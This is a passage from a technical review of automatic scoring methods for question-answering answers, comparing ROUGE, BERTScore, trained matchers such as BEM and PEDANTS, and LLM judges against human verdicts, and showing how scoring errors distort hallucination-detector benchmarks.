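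Newer embedding models still have trouble with negation in search. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), two such models scored documents and versions edited to support the negated claim. Across all edit sizes, one model scored the original higher in 54–61% of pairs and the other in 49–56%, which is close to guessing. BM25, a word-matching method, did so in about 84% of pairs with the smallest edits. The test compared documents with search queries rather than answers with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about answer scoring.

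### Choosing a pass mark

The right pass mark for BERTScore depends on the model and on whether scores are rescaled. Rescaling with a baseline b of 0.84 turns a raw pass mark of 0.90 into about 0.38. With RoBERTa-large, a raw pass mark of 0.50 would pass almost any pair of English texts. Extra detail in a long answer also lowers its precision against a short reference, as it does with ROUGE.

A pass mark can also fail on a new set of questions when everything else stays the same. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used BERTScore with a pass mark of 0.5 to grade answers from five systems of the time. For a system that gave very short answers, this mark was too lenient on one question set, passing 82.5% of answers when people accepted 68.9%. On another set it was too strict, passing 56.8% of the same system's answers when people accepted 81.5%.

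Wang and colleagues also sorted 100 of BERTScore's errors for each system on the first question set. Depending on the system, they attributed 15–33% of the errors to answers whose scores fell just on the wrong side of the cutoff. Penalties for correct extra detail accounted for 4% of errors for the system with the shortest answers (about 5 tokens on average) and 26% for the system with the longest (about 50). Most of these answers were much shorter than a paragraph, so the percentages may not hold for long-form answers.

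### The missing question

Standard BERTScore compares two texts without using the question they answer. Its score therefore cannot reflect that "secondary school" is an adequate answer to a question about teachers but not to one about schools, or which sentences in a long answer are relevant. Every token counts equally unless the evaluator adds weights, and those weights are based on how rare a token is rather than how relevant it is.

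Wang and colleagues tried to supply the missing context by putting the question in front of both answers. This can improve the embeddings, but it also adds tokens that match almost perfectly. Suppose that a 10-token question matches at 1.0, and that two 5-token answers match the reference at 0.9 and 0.4. Adding the question raises their averages to 0.97 and 0.80, which shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.17. The right pass mark also depends on the length of the question.

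Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported similarly disappointing results in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*. They tested BERTScore on answers, along with a version that also took account of the question and its source passage. Neither version agreed with human judgments better than existing word-overlap measures such as F1. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus note that METEOR, a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, did better than the BERT-based scores in that study.

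## How the two metrics compare with human judges

The worked examples show that ROUGE and BERTScore can go wrong, but not how often they do so on real answers. Researchers have measured this by checking how closely each metric agrees with human judges. Their results are hard to compare because some teams asked judges whether two answers meant the same thing, while others asked whether an answer was correct or which of two answers was better. A metric that does well on one of these tasks may do badly on another.

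### Judging equivalence

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* comes closest to testing equivalence itself. A small language model answered 450 factual questions in one sentence each, and human raters gave four verdicts on whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. Raters were told to accept extra detail if the meaning stayed the same, and to ignore what they knew about the subject. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

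| Scorer | Kappa with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| BERTScore, pass mark 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall, pass mark 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human | 0.83–0.86 |

The LLM judge agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. BERTScore agreed with them less than ROUGE-L did at its usual pass mark of 0.3, even though the researchers had chosen the BERTScore pass mark that best matched the raters. ROUGE-L at 0.5 showed no agreement with the raters, probably because hardly any full sentence can score that high against a reference of a few words.

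The best pass mark for ROUGE-L also depended on the question set. On trivia questions, a mark of 0.1 gave a kappa of 0.41–0.47, while a mark of 0.3 gave only 0.07–0.09. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, a mark of 0.1 gave a kappa of only 0.10–0.13, while a mark of 0.3 gave 0.38–0.48. A mark tuned on either set would have worked poorly on the other.

Recall did much better than F1 here. With a pass mark of 1.0, an answer passes only if it contains every word of the reference in order, which is a sensible test when the reference is a name or a date. It would be useless for a paragraph-length reference, since almost no correct answer repeats a whole paragraph.

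### Judging long answers

The studies of long answers asked raters about quality rather than equivalence. In the largest of them, Fan and colleagues collected 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions. Most comparisons were in English, from Reddit, and 1,193 were in Chinese, from examination papers. Experts first checked that each reference covered the key points. The test was whether a metric's scores matched the raters' judgment of which answer covered more of the reference, with ties allowed. The last row of the table shows how well three other people, all with doctorates, matched the raters' choices.

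| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| People | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |

An accuracy of 53% is only a little better than tossing a coin between the two answers, which would have been right about 47% of the time. Chance is this high, even with three possible verdicts, because people called few ties. When the team removed those ties, average accuracy rose only to 55.7% for ROUGE and 56.3% for BERTScore. Both metrics rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so they must have got nearly all the ties wrong. The small rise therefore implies that ties made up only about 3.5% of the English comparisons and 7.5% of the Chinese ones.

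BERTScore's slight lead also depends on how the two languages are averaged. The published average gives them equal weight, although English has five times as many comparisons. Weighting every comparison equally puts ROUGE ahead, 54.6% to 53.8%. In English, the opposite of the length rule would have done about as well as either metric. Excluding ties, the length rule was right 42.7% of the time, so its opposite would have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ROUGE.

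The test was hard by design. The team paired human answers with similar marks or numbers of votes, and took the machine answers from two models of similar strength. The metrics would probably do better on pairs with one good answer and one poor one. People still managed about 80% on the same pairs, so the difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. (LLM judges did somewhat better than the two metrics and also fell well short of people.)

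An earlier study by Xu and colleagues found much the same when it compared the metrics with subject experts' preferences between answers, using another answer from the same Reddit thread as the reference. On 109 pairs, ROUGE matched the expert's choice 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%. On a larger set of 129 pairs, choosing the longer answer matched the expert's choice 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs.

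The team also reused judgments from older studies. In 419 comparisons from Krishna and colleagues, each between a human answer and a machine answer, ROUGE matched the judges' choice 43% of the time and BERTScore 46%. Both did worse than random guessing, while always choosing the human answer would have matched 81% of the time.

These preference results are weak evidence about equivalence. The experts saw no reference, so they could prefer an answer for making a good point that the reference lacked. Even a perfect test of equivalence would not have matched their preferences in such cases. This objection applies less to Fan and colleagues' results, because their raters did judge answers against a reference, though not for equivalence.

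### Why results vary between question sets

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these ratings and each metric's scores. The correlation is 1 when both rank the answers in the same order, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The last column is for an LLM judge given detailed marking instructions.

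| Question set | Answers rated | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: factual questions with more than one reading | 343 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE: open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers | 1,386 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval: factual questions about Wikipedia pages | 350 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

On WikiEval, both metrics did better than the LLM judge. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. WikiEval's questions have definite answers, so a good response has to contain much the same facts as the reference. ANTIQUE's questions are open-ended, and two good answers to a request for advice may have little in common. A good point that is missing from the reference can't raise the score on either metric.

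ASQA's questions are also factual, but each can be read in several ways, and each reading has its own short answer. A simple program that counted how many of these short answers appeared in the response had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, far higher than either metric. The program looked only for the key facts, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore also compared the explanation around them.

The overall correlations for ANTIQUE are negative, but the correlations within single models average slightly above zero, at about 0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.02 for BERTScore. The negative figures therefore seem to come from pooling all the answers, which would mean that the metrics tended to give lower scores to the models that people rated more highly. Length may be part of the reason, since scores on both metrics fell as answers got longer. The figures for single models are unstable, however. On ASQA,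 where each model had only about 49 rated answers, the correlation for ROUGE-L ranged from −0.02 for one model to 0.53 for another.

### A more favourable result for BERTScore

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) reported in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* that BERTScore agreed with human raters almost as well as GPT-4 did on tasks with long answers. Three raters scored each output's correctness from 1 to 3, and the team compared the metrics with the majority score.

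Their measure was pairwise accuracy. For every pair of outputs, a metric is right if it ranks them as people did, or if it declares a tie when people gave both the same mark. BERTScore almost never gives two outputs the same score, so the team counted any difference below a cutoff as a tie. These are the results for the tasks in English:

| Method | Long-answer tasks | Short-answer tasks |
|---|---|---|
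| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.50 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The study's design helps explain why its results were stronger than those elsewhere. Many of the "long" answers were short compared with Reddit explanations. The tasks included writing titles and paraphrasing questions, and the references were often a single sentence, which is close to what BERTScore was designed for. The sample was also small, with 15 items for each of the 20 tasks.

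Ties matter even more, because people gave both outputs the same mark in about 56% of pairs across the English tasks. With that many ties, a metric that scored every pair as a tie would have a pairwise accuracy of 0.56, slightly above BERTScore's 0.54. This comparison is rough because the long-answer tasks may have had more or fewer ties than average. The team also chose each metric's cutoff to fit the same data they tested it on, which would tend to inflate BERTScore's accuracy.

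GPT-4 did poorly on the long-answer tasks. One task asked for a paraphrase with as many changes as possible, and GPT-4 often gave full marks to outputs with only a trivial change, such as replacing "bring" with "take". BERTScore had a similar weakness on a related task, where it rewarded similar meaning without measuring whether enough words had changed. The two scores are therefore close largely because GPT-4 did poorly. Doostmohammadi and colleagues concluded that all the metrics struggled with long answers.

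Together with the WikiEval result, the study suggests that BERTScore is most useful when the reference is short or the question has one definite answer. The study gives little reason to trust BERTScore on open-ended explanations. These studies also don't show that BERTScore is generally better than ROUGE on long answers, because their ranking changes from study to study and the gap is usually small.

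### How a biased scorer distorts other research

When researchers use ROUGE scores to test hallucination detectors, which flag false answers, errors in those scores distort the test results.

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score without using the reference. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

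Suppose a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Now suppose that ROUGE wrongly marks one of the true answers as false. If it is the answer with a suspicion score of 0.1, the measured AUROC falls to 0.50. If it is the one with 0.5, the measured AUROC rises to 1. The detector is the same in both cases, but the AUROC rises in the second because ROUGE makes the same mistake as the detector.

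*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves this point in general. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, p the share of answers marked true that really are true, and q the share of answers marked false that really are false. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the paper's formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

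With p and q both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.74, and one with 0.70 would measure 0.66. Every detector moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same as long as p + q is greater than 1. When the errors are related to the detector's scores, the order can change because the errors favour some detectors over others, and collecting more answers does not correct this.

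Answer length is one reason the detector's and the scorer's errors can be related. A common detector uses the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks more suspicious whether or not it is true. ROUGE also tends to mark long answers wrong when the references are short. The detector and the scorer then agree about long answers because of their length rather than their truth.

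The researchers tested this with eight detection methods, four models and four sets of questions. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its verdict was −0.6 for ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3, −0.7 for BERTScore and about zero for the LLM judge. Used as a detector, length was competitive under the first two metrics but came last under the LLM judge.

### What happened to published detectors

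*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large the distortion can be. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on the Mistral model's answers to real search queries, calculated with each set of marks.

| Detector | Marks from ROUGE-L | Marks from LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (how spread out the model's internal activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (how consistent the activations are across several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
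| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words, on average) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how many different meanings appear in several answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Counting tokens beats every detector in the table when answers are marked with ROUGE. Semantic entropy ranks last with ROUGE marks but first with the judge's, so a researcher who used ROUGE to choose between these methods would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

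The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, a figure that comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Measured against the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. Perhaps the most useful comparison is with guessing, which would score 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

Some detectors scored higher when the judge replaced ROUGE. For the Llama model, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on trivia questions, and another method based on the model's uncertainty rose from 0.521 to 0.605 on the search queries. Inaccurate marks can therefore make a detector look either worse or better than it is.

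To isolate the effect of length, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding claims. With ROUGE marks, AUROC on the search queries rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two question sets.

The F1 formula suggests why. If the reference is "1813" and the answer is "Published in 1813", the one shared word gives a score of 2/(1 + 3), or 0.50, and the answer passes. If the answer is repeated once, the score falls to 2/(1 + 6), or 0.29, and it fails, although it is still true. As repetition pushes more true answers below the pass mark, the pass/fail labels depend more on length and less on truth, so any detector that responds to length will appear to improve.

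Length does seem to carry some information. The researchers showed the models five examples of brief answers, then averaged the length of ten answers to each question. Measured against the judge's marks, this average reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across the three question sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. False answers in these tests tended to be longer. Length came last in the other study, but the prompt there asked for a single complete sentence, which may have left less variation in length.

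### How far to trust the judge's marks

These comparisons assume that the LLM judge's marks are better than ROUGE's. To test this, the researchers collected three human verdicts on each of 200 Mistral answers. Precision here is the share of answers the scorer marked false that people also considered false, and recall is the share of answers people considered false that the scorer also marked false.

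| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, pass mark 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

These numbers fit a sample in which people considered 70 of the 200 answers false. Each scorer caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also marked 100 acceptable answers as false, compared with 24 for the judge. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many false answers, which contradicts the high recall and low precision reported in the paper's table and abstract.

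The researchers deliberately included cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the precision of 0.401 is not an estimate for ordinary answers. The sample must also have included cases in which they agreed, because ROUGE made 103 errors and the judge 27, which allows at most 130 disagreements. Selection doesn't explain the whole problem, since ROUGE also passed far fewer of Mistral's answers than the judge did on the full set of search queries.

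BERTScore would not have been a good replacement. The researchers also measured how well each metric separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected. Averaged over the three question sets, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's. BERTScore had 0.769 and 0.730. (These figures measure agreement with the LLM judge rather than with people.)

AUROC does not depend on a pass mark, so ROUGE's fairly high AUROC scores suggest that it ranked these answers reasonably well and that much of its error came from the fixed pass mark of 0.3. This fits the study of equivalence, where ROUGE agreed more closely with people at a mark of 0.1. A better mark would still not remove the bias against long answers.

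All of this evidence comes from short references and from prompts that asked for brief answers. With paragraph-length references the bias could reverse, because extra words can then raise a ROUGE score. A detector that tends to flag short answers might look better than it is.

Label errors remain a concern in newer work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, with three sets of labels whose errors vary from one answer to another. The paper reports that these errors made detection worse and that a basic LLM judge was competitive with specialised detectors.

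An LLM judge can also share a bias with the detector it helps evaluate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* warns that this is likely when the same model does both jobs, since its errors as a judge may match its errors as a detector. Vocabulary and writing style could also cause a shared bias, and would be harder to notice than length. The paper therefore recommends checking a judge against human verdicts before using it on a new task or set of questions.

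## Models trained to match short answers

A short-answer equivalence model learns from human verdicts which differences between answers matter, whereas ROUGE and BERTScore apply fixed formulas. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people whether the two answers in each pair are interchangeable, and train a classifier to predict their verdicts. The best-known example is BEM (BERT matching), which Bulian and colleagues released in 2022 together with the human ratings used to train it.

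### How BEM was built

The pairs came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase copied from the passage. To get realistic candidates for training, the team split SQuAD's training questions into five parts. They trained a question-answering model on four parts, had it answer the fifth, and repeated this until every part had predictions. For testing, they took predictions from three other systems on separate questions. They dropped predictions identical to a reference and sent the rest to raters.

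Each rater saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate, and answered up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it tell the asker at least as much as the reference, without dropping anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

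A "yes" to either of the first two questions ended the rating. Otherwise, a pair counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to the third question and "yes" to the fourth. For the drug answer without its pregnancy warning, the ratings would be no, no, yes, no. The team collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs and used 9,090 of the pairs, with one rating each, for training.

BEM is a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned on those pairs. It scores a candidate as follows:

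1. The program joins the candidate, the reference and the question into one text, in that order, with markers between them.
2. BERT processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word can depend on both answers and on the question.
3. The classifier gives a probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. The usual pass mark is 0.5.

The second step is the main difference from BERTScore, which runs each answer through the model separately. Training took one pass through the data and less than five minutes on a specialised chip.

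### Accuracy on short answers

The table gives the share of test pairs on which each scorer agreed with the raters. Token F1 is the same calculation as ROUGE-1 F1. For the last column, the team chose the pass mark that worked best on the training pairs.

| Scorer | Pass mark 0.5 | Tuned pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
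| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Exact match marks every pair here as different because the team had removed the identical ones, so 54.7% is the accuracy of always answering "different". Tuning cuts BEM's lead over token F1 from about 14 points to 7. BEM barely needs tuning, which helps an evaluator who has no labelled answers.

Bulian and colleagues also varied the model's input, using one system's predictions. Accuracy was 89.3% with the two answers alone, 90.7% with the question added, and 89.5% with the passage added as well. Adding the question meant the model judged about 35 more of the 2,448 pairs correctly. Only two or three of the 100 examples the team inspected needed a close look at the passage, which is also the longest part of the input and mostly irrelevant, so they left it out.

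BEM also depended less on having several references. With one reference per question instead of an average of three, the three systems' scores fell by about 7.5 points under token F1 and about 4 under BEM.

To check BEM on harder material, the team compared its verdicts with their own on 300 answers to open-domain questions, which come without a passage. The two matched on 87% of the answers. But the answering system still copied its answers from passages it had retrieved, so this tested BEM on new questions more than on a new style of answer.

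### Other designs

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, had earlier proposed a cross-encoder that takes the two answers together as input, but not the question. It was trained on general sentence pairs rated for similarity. The model gave "40,000" and "tens of thousands" a score of 0.55, close to the human score of 0.50. On systems' answers to open-domain questions, its correlation with human labels was 0.54 when the answer and reference shared a word, compared with 0.37 for token F1. When they shared none, as in 3,118 of 3,658 pairs, the cross-encoder's correlation fell to 0.31.

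LERC, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes the passage, the question and both answers and predicts a similarity rating from 1 to 5. It was trained on 40,000 human ratings. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested it on three sets of 200 phrase pairs. LERC clearly beat token F1 on one set, by 88.0% to 79.5%, and the two were close on the others, where LERC scored 85.0% and 88.5% and token F1 scored 84.0% and 91.0%. LERC's gains came from paraphrases with no words in common. On BEM's test pairs, LERC reached 80.7% with a tuned pass mark, slightly below tuned token F1.

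*CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the neural network with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features are the words in the question and both answers, with more weight on rare words, plus token precision, recall and F1. The classifier takes up less than 1 MB, compared with 440 MB for a BERT matcher. The team trained it on BEM's pairs, plus about 4,000 that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate rules from quiz competitions and 1,688 that the team marked by hand.

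In *PEDANTS* (2024), Li, Mondal and colleagues added a step that first predicts the type of question and which quiz rule applies. Comparing "Joseph Biden" with "Joe Biden" gives a token F1 of 0.5, as does comparing "2021" with "Jan 20, 2021". Only the first pair should be marked correct, because it is a variant of a name, whereas the question for the second asked for a date. PEDANTS scored 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. If a word such as "chilly" did not occur in its training data, however, PEDANTS relies on little more than word overlap.

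### Contrasting answers

BEM did badly when the questions changed more sharply. The *CFMatch* team marked 1,688 answers to ROPES, a set of questions about cause and effect in a described situation, and counted each scorer's disagreements with their marks:

| Scorer | Disagreements out of 1,688 |
|---|---|
| Token F1, pass mark 0.3 | 303 |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.5 | 51 |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.7 | 100 |
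| BEM | 702 |

BEM was wrong on 42% of the answers, and token F1 at its best pass mark on 3%. The pairs that BEM wrongly accepted included "more" and "less", "Wednesday" and "Thursday", and "turn off" and "on". Word overlap handles these easily because contrasting one-word answers share nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to similar embeddings and to training on SQuAD alone. The balance of the training data may have contributed, since raters accepted about 70% of the training pairs. (The team was building a competitor to BEM and did the marking itself, but such a large gap is unlikely to come from marking alone.)

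Retraining helps only partly. In the *PEDANTS* tests, a larger matcher trained for the same task still treated pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right" as matches. *CFMatch* reports a test on 371 responses from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, chosen because they were hard to judge. Accepting every response would have agreed with the experts on 68% of them. A BERT matcher agreed on 27%, or 34% after training on the larger set, and the best small classifier agreed on 36%.

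### Results on wordier answers

Developers designed these matchers between 2020 and 2024 for answers of a few words. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that automated evaluation models could replace word matching in some circumstances, but not for long answers from large language models.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran the most recent test of BEM and PEDANTS in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They scored 998 answers to factual questions and had people check the facts in 400 of them. In this table, lenient error is the average score given to incorrect answers, and strict error is how far below 1 correct answers score on average. Balanced error is the average of the two. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one.

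| Scorer | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| Does the answer contain a reference? | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

The trained matchers, BEM and PEDANTS, are mainly too lenient. Checking only whether the answer contains a reference gave a lower balanced error than either matcher. Both ranked answers slightly better than that check, however, so a higher pass mark might remove some of their errors.

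The answers come from the collection Wang and colleagues built from five systems, with the chatbot answers gathered mainly in April 2023. The results therefore show how the matchers handle full chatbot replies, but not replies from 2026 models.

The human labels also record whether an answer is factually correct rather than whether it agrees with the reference. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the collection marks as incorrect are factually correct, and any scorer that relies on references will look too strict on those. BEM's leniency is harder to explain this way, because only about 4% of the answers marked as correct were factually wrong.

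FactForm, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, avoids relying entirely on the references. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone, then condenses the results into a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer at this stage, so the answer cannot influence the evidence.
2. An LLM judge fills in a form. The form covers whether the answer commits to one claim, how that claim relates to the references, whether the note supports it, and whether the answer states anything false about the thing asked. If the answer differs from the references and the note is silent, the judge uses its own knowledge.
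3. A program converts the form into a score. A reference match gets 1. Otherwise, support from the note gives 1 and contradiction gives 0, with values in between when the note is silent. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.
4. The final score is 0.9 times the form's score plus 0.1 times the judge's own estimate that the answer is correct.

For example, if an answer matches the reference but contains such a false statement, and the judge gives the answer a probability of 0.3, its score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.255.

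FactForm's advantage came from answers judged incorrect against the references. On answers marked correct in the collection, the LLM judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm is therefore a better test of correctness, but this is not evidence that it is a better test of equivalence. Feng and colleagues did not test it on long-form answers.

### A matcher trained on newer models' output

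Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier of the same general kind as BEM, but on far more varied answers. They collected responses from 36 open models to questions with a definite answer and had a large language model mark about a million of them for training. People agreed with 97.5% of the marks in a sample of 3,212. The classifier has 210 million parameters, about twice as many as BEM.

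The next table shows how often each method agreed with the large model's marks. The pattern rules extract a final answer from the response and compare it with the reference.

| Type of question | Pattern rules | Classifier without question | Classifier with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Answer found in a passage | 73.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

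Including the question in the input helped most when the answer was a phrase from a passage, which is also the type of answer closest to BEM's. The style of the training answers also mattered. In the main tests, the models had to end with a clearly labelled final answer. A classifier trained on answers in that style reached 84.3% on free-form responses to passage questions, while one trained on free-form responses reached 91.6%.

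These results suggest that BEM's trouble with newer answers comes at least partly from its training data, and that a small classifier can score answers adequately if its training answers resemble those it scores. The responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, but the reference was a letter, a number or a short phrase, so the classifier had to find one short answer in a long text. That is easier than comparing two explanations point by point. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions with objectively verifiable answers.

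### The effect on choosing a confidence rule

Feng and colleagues also measured how scoring errors affect a later decision. A model can output a probability that its answer is right, called its confidence. An evaluator can use that confidence as it stands or adjust it with a rule fitted to labelled answers. To choose between rules, the evaluator compares their Brier scores, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

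Suppose rules a and b give an answer confidences pₐ and p_b. With label ℓ, the answer adds (pₐ − ℓ)² − (p_b − ℓ)² to the difference between their totals. If a scorer's mark s replaces the true label Y, the squared confidences cancel and the difference changes by:

−2(pₐ − p_b)(s − Y)

In one case from the study, an adjusted rule lowered the confidence in a correct answer from 1.00 to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which shifted the comparison between the two rules by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1), or −0.56, in favour of the less confident one. A strict scorer therefore favours cautious rules, and by the same formula a scorer that gives high marks to wrong answers favours confident ones. Scoring errors don't affect the comparison where both rules give the same confidence.

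In a pilot with 141 answers from two language models, the chosen rules scored 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact match but 0.103 worse under human labels. BEM and PEDANTS did better than exact match on a set of 193 pilot answers, where both ranked raw confidence first, as the human labels did.

On 144 answers to new questions, BEM and PEDANTS both picked an adjusted rule that was worse by 0.017 and 0.015. The reference-based LLM judges also picked adjusted rules. FactForm picked raw confidence on both these and the 998 older answers, but its developers had used answers from both sets to design it. BEM, PEDANTS and the LLM judges also picked raw confidence on the older answers, where it was within 0.002 of the best rule.

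Despite its high average error, BEM was thus not a much worse guide than an LLM judge for this decision. The models in the pilot were told to answer concisely, so the result is weak evidence about paragraph-length answers.

### Limits that matter for long answers

BEM's training on extracted phrases affects how it treats added detail. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts a more specific answer, such as one with a middle name or a more precise date. In SQuAD, a candidate's extra words came from the source passage, so they were usually true. A chatbot may invent the details it adds, and a paragraph usually contains many that its reference lacks.

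The order of the inputs also matters, because BEM learned a one-way relation. A symmetrised version, which treats the two answers alike, scored 84.6% on the test pairs, against 89.7% for the standard version. As a consistency check, an evaluator could run BEM in both orders and require both to pass.

Length is a harder constraint. Both answers, the question and four markers must fit within BERT's limit of 512 tokens. With a 20-token question, that leaves 244 tokens for each answer, or roughly 180 words. BERTScore allows about twice as much because it processes each answer separately. If the software cuts off the end of an overlong input, it removes the question first. CFMatch has no fixed limit because it works from word counts, but these lose the order of the words, and with it much of what a long answer claims.

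A model with a larger input limit would still lack suitable training examples. BEM's raters judged pairs of phrases, so its training data contain no answers that match the reference on nine points and contradict it on the tenth.

Bulian and colleagues left long answers out of scope. For future work on them, they suggested a method in which a reading model first "summarizes" each answer and BEM then compares the summaries, but they did not test it.

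## Ways to shorten a long answer before comparing it

Shortening reduces a finished answer to a phrase or one to two sentences, so that a scorer built for short answers, such as BEM, can handle it. Methods range from copying whatever follows a fixed marker to having a language model rewrite the whole answer. Methods that rewrite more can handle more kinds of answers, but their results are harder to check for changes in meaning.

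Asking the model for a short answer in the first place produces a new answer that may differ from the long one, so it is not a way of shortening. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on questions whose supporting passages could be out of date, and one did markedly better when it wrote long answers.

A limit on output length cuts off long answers instead of shortening them. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems. A 256-token limit cut off 59% of the responses, and accuracy was 52%. With a 1,024-token limit, almost every response finished and accuracy was 93%.

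Many evaluators ask for a full explanation that includes a labelled final answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions, tells models to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. This format keeps the full explanation and makes the final answer easy to find, but the model may state conditions on its answer only in the explanation.

### Matching a fixed pattern

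The simplest way to shorten an answer is with a regular expression, a rule that searches for a pattern of characters, such as a number after "the answer is". It returns the matching text, or nothing if there is no match. It works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters in a predictable format.

Verma tested how much the choice of rule matters by applying three rules to the same saved responses:

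| Rule | Marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after an equals sign | 720 | 54.6% |

The marker rule missed answers that appeared elsewhere in the response, while the phrase rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule did best here, but it would fail on any response that ends with a different number, such as a date or a check of the result.

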